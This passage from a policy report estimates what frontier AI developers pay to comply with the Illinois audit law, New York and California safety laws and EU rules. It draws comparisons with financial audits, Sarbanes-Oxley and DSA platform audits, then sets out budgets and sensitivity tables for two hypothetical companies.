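Most of the gap comes from the amount of work. At the $3,000 a day assumed for AI auditors, Alphabet's $37.9 million would pay for about 12,600 auditor-days, or 50 people working for a year, compared with 160 days for the Illinois audit in the earlier example. Accounting firms give much of the routine checking to lower-paid junior staff, so the number of days at Alphabet is probably higher.

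#### Standards and evidence

Financial auditors have a settled method. Accounting rules determine when a company may count a sale as revenue, and auditing standards describe what evidence supports the number. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors' work. Auditors can also get evidence from outside the company, such as by asking a bank to confirm a balance.

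Unlike a financial auditor, an AI auditor has few accepted rules or independent records to rely on. If a developer ran a biological-weapons test on a model but gave the model only ten minutes per question, no accepted rule would determine whether that was long enough, and an outsider would usually have no independent record to compare with the developer's account.

The lack of standards could raise or lower the price. One auditor might do very little work, since no inspector will object, and charge a low fee. Another might charge extra because it can't predict how much evidence it will need to defend its conclusion in court.

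Frontier AI models also change faster than company accounts, which keep much the same structure from one year to the next. A developer may replace its leading model several times between audits.

#### Experience and competition

Long relationships make financial audits cheaper. Deloitte has audited Microsoft since the company went public in 1986, and Microsoft's audit committee says Deloitte's familiarity with the business leads to lower fees. In FERF's survey of 95 finance professionals, 51% had worked with their current auditor for more than a decade. AI auditors will start without that knowledge, so their first fees should be high for the amount of checking they do.

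Competition can also lower fees. At least one FERF respondent kept its auditor but negotiated a reduction of 25% to 30% by inviting bids from other firms. The same discount on a $480,000 AI audit would save $120,000 to $144,000. But this works only if another qualified firm wants the job, and an AI developer may struggle to find one.

Accounting firms have a weak financial reason to enter the AI audit market quickly. Total US audit fees reached a record $18.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), and the four largest firms earned 69% of them. If eight frontier developers each paid $1 million, the Illinois market would be worth $8 million a year, less than 0.05% of total US audit fees. A large firm might still enter to gain experience in case the market grows, or to keep a client that already buys its financial audit.

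Automation may not save clients much either. Financial auditors already use AI to review documents, choose samples and look for unusual transactions, and some of their clients are asking who keeps the savings. If a firm that audits AI developers halved its reading time, it could likewise keep the savings as profit unless a competitor charged less.

### The company's own work under Sarbanes-Oxley

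Audit fees leave out the hours that a company's employees spend preparing for the audit. The best evidence on those hours comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The act requires managers to assess their financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must check the controls too. Employees therefore have to write down how each control works, test it and keep the results.

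This resembles what a frontier developer will need to do for an Illinois auditor. An employee testing a financial system might check whether a manager approved each of 25 payments. At an AI developer, the employee might do the same check on 25 requests for access to model weights.

KPMG's *The 2025 SOX Survey* (2025) found that companies spent an average of $2.3 million and 15,581 hours, equal to almost eight full-time employees, on their Sarbanes-Oxley programs in fiscal 2024. That works out to $148 an hour, very close to the $150 assumed for staff time in the examples for AI developers. The match is partly luck, because the $2.3 million may include software and payments to outside firms. But it suggests that $150 is a reasonable rate for compliance work at a large company, even though a frontier developer's researchers cost more.

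The survey also gives a rough check on the ratio of a company's own costs to its auditor's fee. The $2.3 million average is 29% of the median S&P 500 audit fee and 82% of the average audit fee at all companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission ($2.8 million, calculated from Ideagen's totals). In the earlier Illinois example, the developer's own costs of $217,500 were 45% of the $480,000 audit fee, which is between those two percentages. The three sets of companies differ, so this shows only that the estimate is not wildly out of proportion.

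The hours are a stronger reason for doubt. The Illinois example allows 1,050 staff hours, about a fifteenth of the average Sarbanes-Oxley program. An AI audit should need less time because it covers far fewer transactions, but the low figure also depends on the company already keeping good records. A developer that had to build and test its controls from nothing could need several times as many hours. At 5,000 hours, for example, staff time alone would cost $750,000.

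#### Costs did not settle down

Compliance may not become cheaper once companies have written their procedures and auditors know what to look for. Ten years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, far more companies reported rising compliance costs and audit fees than falling ones, according to the Journal of Accountancy. One reason was that government inspectors had found weaknesses in auditors' work on internal controls, which put pressure on auditors to check more.

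The increases continued:

- In the IFAC data, the average US audit fee rose from 0.35% of revenue in 2013 to 0.39% in 2018.
- Companies spent "significantly more" on compliance in 2015 than in 2014, when the average for 2015 was just over $1 million (Protiviti's *SOX Compliance* (2016)).
- Among companies past their second year of compliance, average costs rose 18% between 2021 and 2022, as BizTechReports' *20 Years After Passage of Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Companies Face Continuing Struggle* describes.
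- In KPMG's survey, 45% of organizations reported higher costs than the year before, and the average number of computer systems covered had more than doubled in two years.

The $1 million and $2.3 million averages come from surveys with different respondents, so they don't prove that costs more than doubled. Inflation and company growth also explain part of the rise in dollar costs. The increase in fees as a share of revenue is better evidence, since inflation raises both fees and revenue. None of these figures measures the immediate effect of the 2002 law, and a company can't use them to predict what an AI audit will cost in its second year.

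They do make the $75,000 saving estimated earlier for a second AI audit less certain. An 18% increase on a $480,000 fee would be $86,400, which is more than the saving. If a government created a regulator to inspect AI auditors, fees might rise further, because auditors would do more testing and keep more records to satisfy the inspectors. That extra work would also make the audits more reliable for customers.

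People still disagree about whether Sarbanes-Oxley is worth its cost. In March, The IIA (2026), a professional body for internal auditors, published proposals to modernize the law while Congress was considering a review of its cost and effectiveness.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer comparison than financial auditing. It regulates how online services deal with illegal content and other risks to users. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 23 services in the second round of audits, which covered 2024 and 2025.

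Like an Illinois auditor, a DSA auditor checks whether a technology company has obeyed its legal duties, many of which require judgment. For example, platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The auditor must cover all of a service's DSA obligations and give a clear opinion on whether it complied, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Unlike Illinois so far, the European Commission has also adopted rules on how platforms should check an auditor's skills and independence, and on the principles auditors should apply.

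Like Illinois, the DSA text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it also bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Deloitte has audited Microsoft for about 40 years. A limit makes it harder for an auditor and its client to become too comfortable with each other, but the client has to pay each new auditor to learn its business.

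#### What Meta's filings reveal about the price

The platforms do not appear to publish the price of these audits, but Meta's filings give an upper limit on what it paid Ernst & Young. Meta reports a category of "audit-related fees" that includes the firm's checks on Meta's compliance with the DSA, reports on the controls in Meta's information systems, and other assurance work.

Meta's *Publicly Traded Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2025) shows that these fees rose from $1.7 million in 2023 to $7.2 million in 2024 and were $7.0 million in 2025. DSA audits began in this period and may account for much of the $5.5 million increase, but Meta doesn't divide the total among the three kinds of work. Ernst & Young's DSA work in 2025 therefore cost Meta no more than $7.0 million and possibly much less. Alphabet and Microsoft don't mention the DSA in the notes to their fee tables, so their totals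 don't help narrow this range.

The $7.0 million ceiling for Meta's DSA audit is 27% of what Meta paid for its financial audit and 0.0035% of its revenue. The same percentage of Anthropic's annualized revenue would be $2.4 million. An Illinois audit should cost less than Meta's DSA audit because it covers fewer duties and far fewer decisions about individual users. The estimate of $500,000 to $1 million for an Illinois audit is consistent with that, but Meta's DSA audit may have cost much less than the ceiling, so the comparison can't confirm the estimate.

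Ernst & Young also audits Alphabet's accounts, which shows that a large accounting firm will take on this kind of work for a technology company whose accounts it audits. If such firms move into AI audits, developers may find it convenient to hire their financial auditor, but they would first need to check that their other business with the firm doesn't create a financial interest that Illinois forbids.

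#### Paying for the regulator

Platforms also pay the Commission for supervising them. In 2024 it charged the largest platforms €58.2 million to cover its enforcement work, staff and administration for the following year (Kroet, 2025). Divided equally among 23 services, that would be €2.5 million each, more than the estimated cost of an Illinois audit. Several platforms have challenged the fees in court.

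The Commission caps each company's share of the bill at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a very large company that makes no profit can pay nothing. If New York adopted a similar cap when dividing its new AI office's costs, a developer with billions of dollars in revenue could avoid the fee in any year it lost money, and its profitable competitors would have to cover the difference.

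## Adding up a year's bill

The budget in this section is for two invented companies in 2028, the first year in which all four regimes apply in full. The smaller has $510 million in revenue and releases one model a year, while the larger has $50 billion and releases six. Every model takes more than 10^26 operations to train and is on sale in the EU. Both count as large frontier developers under the state laws.

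### The inputs

| Input | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $150 an hour | $150 an hour | Assumed |
| Outside counsel | $1,000 an hour | $1,000 an hour | Assumed |
| Framework, state and EU versions | 230 hours | 660 hours | Assumed |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | 2 × 60 hours | 4 × 60 hours | Quarterly schedule set by law; hours assumed |
| Reports for each model | 400 hours | 800 hours | Assumed |
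| Fixed cost of the incident team | $255,000 | $255,000 | Assumed |
| Each reported incident | 96 hours | 96 hours | Assumed |
| Outside evaluation of one model | $353,000 | $833,000 | Experts' daily rate estimated by The Future Society; the rest assumed |
| Audit fee | $500,000 | $1 million | Estimated, from the price ranges in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Staff time for the audit | 400 hours | 1,050 hours | Low figure estimated by a language model; high figure assumed |
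| Fee to each of two state regulators | $125,000 | $500,000 | Assumed |

No developer has reported any of these amounts. The low evaluation figure is for evaluators who take no payment. The regulators' fees are an office's yearly cost divided equally among developers, either $1 million among eight or $2.5 million among five. California and the EU are assumed to charge nothing.

Outside counsel spends 5 hours on each summary, 10 on each incident, 20 on each outside evaluation and 60 on the audit. The framework takes another 20 to 40 hours and each system card 4 to 20.

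The larger developer has more teams to consult, so it needs twice as many staff hours as the smaller developer for its framework, summaries and audit. It reports one incident in the low case and five in the high case, compared with none and one at the smaller developer. Only two of its six models need outside evaluation in the low case, because the other four are "similarly safe" to an earlier model. All six need it in the high case.

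### The totals

| | Smaller, low | Smaller, high | Larger, low | Larger, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and summaries | $52,500 | $135,000 | $105,000 | $270,000 |
| Reports for each model | $60,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| Incident team | $255,000 | $269,400 | $269,400 | $327,000 |
| Outside evaluation | $353,000 | $833,000 | $706,000 | $4,998,000 |
| Annual audit | $560,000 | $1,157,500 | $620,000 | $1,315,000 |
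| Outside counsel | $114,000 | $170,000 | $164,000 | $410,000 |
| Fees to regulators | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,644,500** | **$3,684,900** | **$2,474,400** | **$9,040,000** |
| Share of revenue | 0.32% | 0.72% | 0.005% | 0.018% |
| In-house staff | 1.4 FTE | 2.3 FTE | 3.3 FTE | 8.0 FTE |

The smaller developer's audit cost in the high case, for example, is the $1 million fee plus $157,500 for 1,050 staff hours at $150 an hour. Its total staff time in the high case is 4,526 hours, or 2.3 FTE: 900 hours on the framework and summaries, 800 on the model's reports, 756 on incidents, 1,020 supporting the outside evaluators and 1,050 on the audit. The total excludes on-call weeks because the company pays for those whether or not anyone works.

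Eight FTE is about what an average company in KPMG's survey devotes to its Sarbanes-Oxley program, so even the high case is an ordinary compliance burden for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

Excluding the cost of outside evaluation, which is mostly substantive, the smaller developer's annual bill is $1.3 million to $2.9 million and the larger developer's is $1.8 million to $4.0 million.

### Which inputs matter most

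Each row below changes one input in the high budget and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| One more release that needs outside evaluation | +$993,000 (+27%) | +$993,000 (+11%) |
| One more release that doesn't need it | +$140,000 (+4%) | +$140,000 (+2%) |
| A $300,000 audit, the cheapest at AAL-1 | −$700,000 (−19%) | −$700,000 (−8%) |
| A $3 million audit, assumed for AAL-3 | +$2.0 million (+54%) | +$2.0 million (+22%) |
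| 80% of the first four lines done anyway | −$1.1 million (−29%) | −$5.1 million (−56%) |
| No Illinois law | −$1.7 million (−47%) | −$1.9 million (−21%) |
| No New York law | −$500,000 (−14%) | −$500,000 (−6%) |
| No California law | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| No EU rules | −$1.0 million (−28%) | −$5.5 million (−61%) |

The smaller developer's bill depends most on the audit, while the larger developer's depends most on outside evaluation. This is why the EU rules and the share of work it would do anyway affect the larger developer's bill so much. Releasing three models instead of six would save the larger developer $3.0 million, a third of its bill. Showing that three of the six were similarly safe could save almost as much.

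California's law adds almost no cost for a company that must also comply with the New York and Illinois laws, because those require nearly the same documents and set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. It would add more for a company that had to comply only with California's law, because the company would not otherwise have to write those documents.

The share of the work each company would have done anyway is the hardest input to check, and it probably differs between the two. Stan reports that the six developers that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors also agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. They are supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later. If the larger developer were one of the six and would have done 80% of the audit work anyway, its incremental cost would fall from $4.0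 million to $2.9 million. But the companies made these promises after Illinois had passed its law, so it is hard to tell what they would have done without it.

### Why the smaller developer pays more in proportion

The larger developer has 98 times the smaller one's revenue, but its bill in the high case is only 2.5 times as large. As a share of revenue, the smaller developer's bill is about 40 times the larger one's in the high case and about 65 times in the low case.

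Most of the smaller developer's costs are fixed. In the high case, it would still spend $2.7 million of its $3.7 million if it released no models that year. The larger developer's fixed costs come to $3.1 million. However much they sell, both companies need a framework covering the same topics, an incident team that can respond at any hour and a yearly audit.

#### How the regulators' fees affect the gap

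The fees could widen or narrow the difference, depending on how the states divide them. An equal split would cost each company $1 million in the high case, or 0.2% of the smaller developer's revenue.

Suppose instead that both states split their costs among the covered companies in proportion to revenue, and that those companies had a combined revenue of $700 billion. (Alphabet and Meta alone bring in more than $600 billion.) The smaller developer would then pay about $3,600 and the larger one about $357,000. The smaller developer's total bill would fall from 0.72% of revenue to 0.53%.

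Each company's share also depends on how many companies split the cost, and estimates of that number vary widely. Akerman, a law firm, expects the Illinois law to reach perhaps a dozen companies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of frontier AI laws, from Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 that California's thresholds would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. If the bill were $2.5 million in each of two states, two companies splitting it equally would pay $2.5 million each, while twelve would pay about $417,000 each.

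#### A company just below $500 million

Companies below the revenue threshold avoid most of the state costs. A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue doesn't need a state framework, quarterly summaries, registration or an audit. It must still publish transparency reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes for New York, and report critical safety incidents.

The EU threshold depends on computing rather than revenue, so the company must still meet its requirements. With the same inputs as before, its bill would be $0.7 million to $1.3 million. If it sold nothing in the EU, the high figure would fall to about $304,000, including $90,000 of staff time for a detailed system card that state law does not require from a company of its size.

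Crossing the revenue threshold therefore adds about $0.9 million to $2.3 million a year. Holding back sales to avoid that cost would rarely be worthwhile. If a company kept half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, $4.7 million in new sales would cover even the high figure. That is less than 1% of its revenue, and AI companies that can afford to train frontier models usually hope to grow much faster. Splitting up the company wouldn't help either, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

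The threshold is based on what a company can afford, but a developer with $490 million in revenue could build a model as dangerous as a richer competitor's. According to CSIS, an abandoned version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, but extending the law to them would still have taken new legislation.

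Another option is to base coverage on spending instead of revenue. New York's original act covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). CSIS describes a pending Michigan bill with similar limits. A spending test would cover a well-funded startup with few customers, which might then have to spend $2 million or more on compliance before it had much revenue.

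### Duplication and the case for one federal standard

The duplicated work of following a different law in each state seems small so far for frontier developers, although developers often complain about it. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that New York copied much of California's text directly. They concluded that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden predicted by supporters of a federal law that would override the states. Londono (2026), by contrast, argues for such a law in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is costly.

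They wrote before Illinois added its audit. In the budget, the audit and the fees make up nearly all the cost of having several state laws. Sending an incident report to two more states costs about $600. OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's act and told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for the policy landscape, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

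Small differences between the laws still take up lawyers' time. For example, CSIS reports that Illinois has a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, but the enacted law sets 72 hours. A developer that relied on the 15-day figure could miss the deadline by more than a week. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so the state laws may become less alike.

#### What a federal law would save

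If one federal law replaced the three state laws but kept the same documents, one audit and one regulator's fee, each developer would save about $500,000 in the high case, plus some legal and filing time. That is 14% of the smaller developer's bill and 6% of the larger one's. Removing the audit and all fees as well would raise the savings to $2.2 million for the smaller developer and $2.4 million for the larger one. Most of that would come from ending duties rather than combining them, and the public would lose the independent check. European costs would stay the same in either case.

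CSIS reports that a bipartisan draft released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The three major bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests a less sweeping change, in which states would share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would save developers little money on filing, but it could spare state agencies some duplicated analysis.

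#### The much larger figures in the debate

Some business groups claim far greater savings. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) says that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion over ten years. If eight large developers each saved $2.4 million a year, they would save $192 million over ten years, about 1/3,000 of CCIA's figure.

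The two figures measure different things, and CCIA's doesn't include a compliance cost for frontier developers. CCIA starts from a forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. It then counts the tax revenue from all of that growth, $561 billion, as a benefit of overriding state laws. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. CCIA gets the other $39 billion by assuming, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20% at the professional services firms that work for the government.

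In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that applying Colorado's AI law nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. But that law concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions about people, not catastrophic risks from frontier models. Colorado repealed it before it took effect and passed a narrower law.

Counts of state bills also exaggerate the patchwork of state AI laws. States considered 1,136 AI bills in 2025, but only 136 became law, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. Not all 26 are about frontier models.

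### Costs that no invoice shows

#### A delayed release

If a new model raises a company's revenue by 10%, a one-week delay costs the smaller developer about $1 million in sales ($510 million ÷ 52 × 10%) and the larger one about $96 million. The larger developer's loss is more than ten times its high compliance budget of $9 million.

These figures are lost revenue, not lost profit. If running the model cost half of the revenue, the larger developer would lose $48 million in profit. Some customers would also buy a week later, which would reduce the loss. Even so, if each of its six releases had a 2% chance of a week's delay, the expected loss would be $11.5 million in revenue, more than the budget.

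Most of these duties do not require a developer to wait for anyone's approval. A company can write its state transparency reports while it finishes the model, and the Illinois audit can't block a release. Cooley confirms that New York dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Warnings about delayed releases therefore fit earlier bills better than the current laws. The International Center for Law and Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warned that scarce auditors and long lead times under New York's RAISE Act could slow releases, but it was describing a version that still required audits. In Illinois, a shortage of auditors could make the yearly report late or expensive without delaying a model's release.

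The EU code is more likely to cause a delay, even if outside evaluators start early on a nearly finished version. An evaluator might find a serious problem in the last week, though the delay might then prevent harm.

A licensing system would be much more expensive. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If every approval held up a finished model for four weeks, the smaller developer would lose $3.9 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. The larger one would lose $2.3 billion, or 4.6%, because it would need six approvals a year. Releasing models often would then be a much bigger disadvantage than it is under current laws.

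CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Any sales lost as a result were not a cost of the four regimes in this budget.

#### Researchers' time

The budget prices every staff hour at $150, but an hour of a safety researcher's time may be worth much more to the company. If researchers do 40% of the in-house work in the high case, the smaller developer needs the equivalent of 0.9 full-time researchers and the larger one needs 3.2. That is 4.5% of the smaller developer's safety team if it has 20 people, and 1.6% of the larger developer's if it has 200.

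Yearly averages also understate the workload in the busiest weeks. One release needs up to 1,820 staff hours for its reports and outside evaluation. If researchers do 40% of that work over eight weeks, it would fully occupy more than two of the smaller developer's 20 researchers while the team is also testing the model. Hiring two more people would cover those hours, but few people have the necessary skills, and new employees take time to learn how the company's models work.

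Some of this work is useful to the researchers. Writing down why a model is safe can expose a missing test, and an outside evaluator may find something the team overlooked. Researchers lose time mainly when they reformat results they already understand.

#### Legal exposure

A developer can be fined for breaking a written promise long after publishing it. If it uses the same framework in all three states, each could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. A 5% yearly chance of paying all three maximum fines would add $150,000 to the expected annual cost.

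Europe's larger penalties matter more to a big company. For the larger developer, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, so even a 0.1% chance of it has an expected cost of $1.5 million. That is more than the company's audit costs in the budget.

The cost of private lawsuits is harder to estimate. Akerman considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could use violations of the Illinois act to support other claims, such as claims under consumer protection laws. If the published audit report created a 1% chance of a $50 million settlement, the expected cost would be $500,000, the same as the low estimate for the audit fee.

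Following a federal standard might not remove this exposure. Akerman points out that a developer that chose to comply with Illinois's law through an equivalent federal standard, and then failed to meet that standard, would still violate Illinois law, so the state could act even if the federal government decided not to.

Some of this risk predates the new laws, because companies could already be sued over misleading safety claims. Good records can help an honest developer defend itself. The new laws add the most risk for a company that publishes specific promises without checking whether its teams can keep them.
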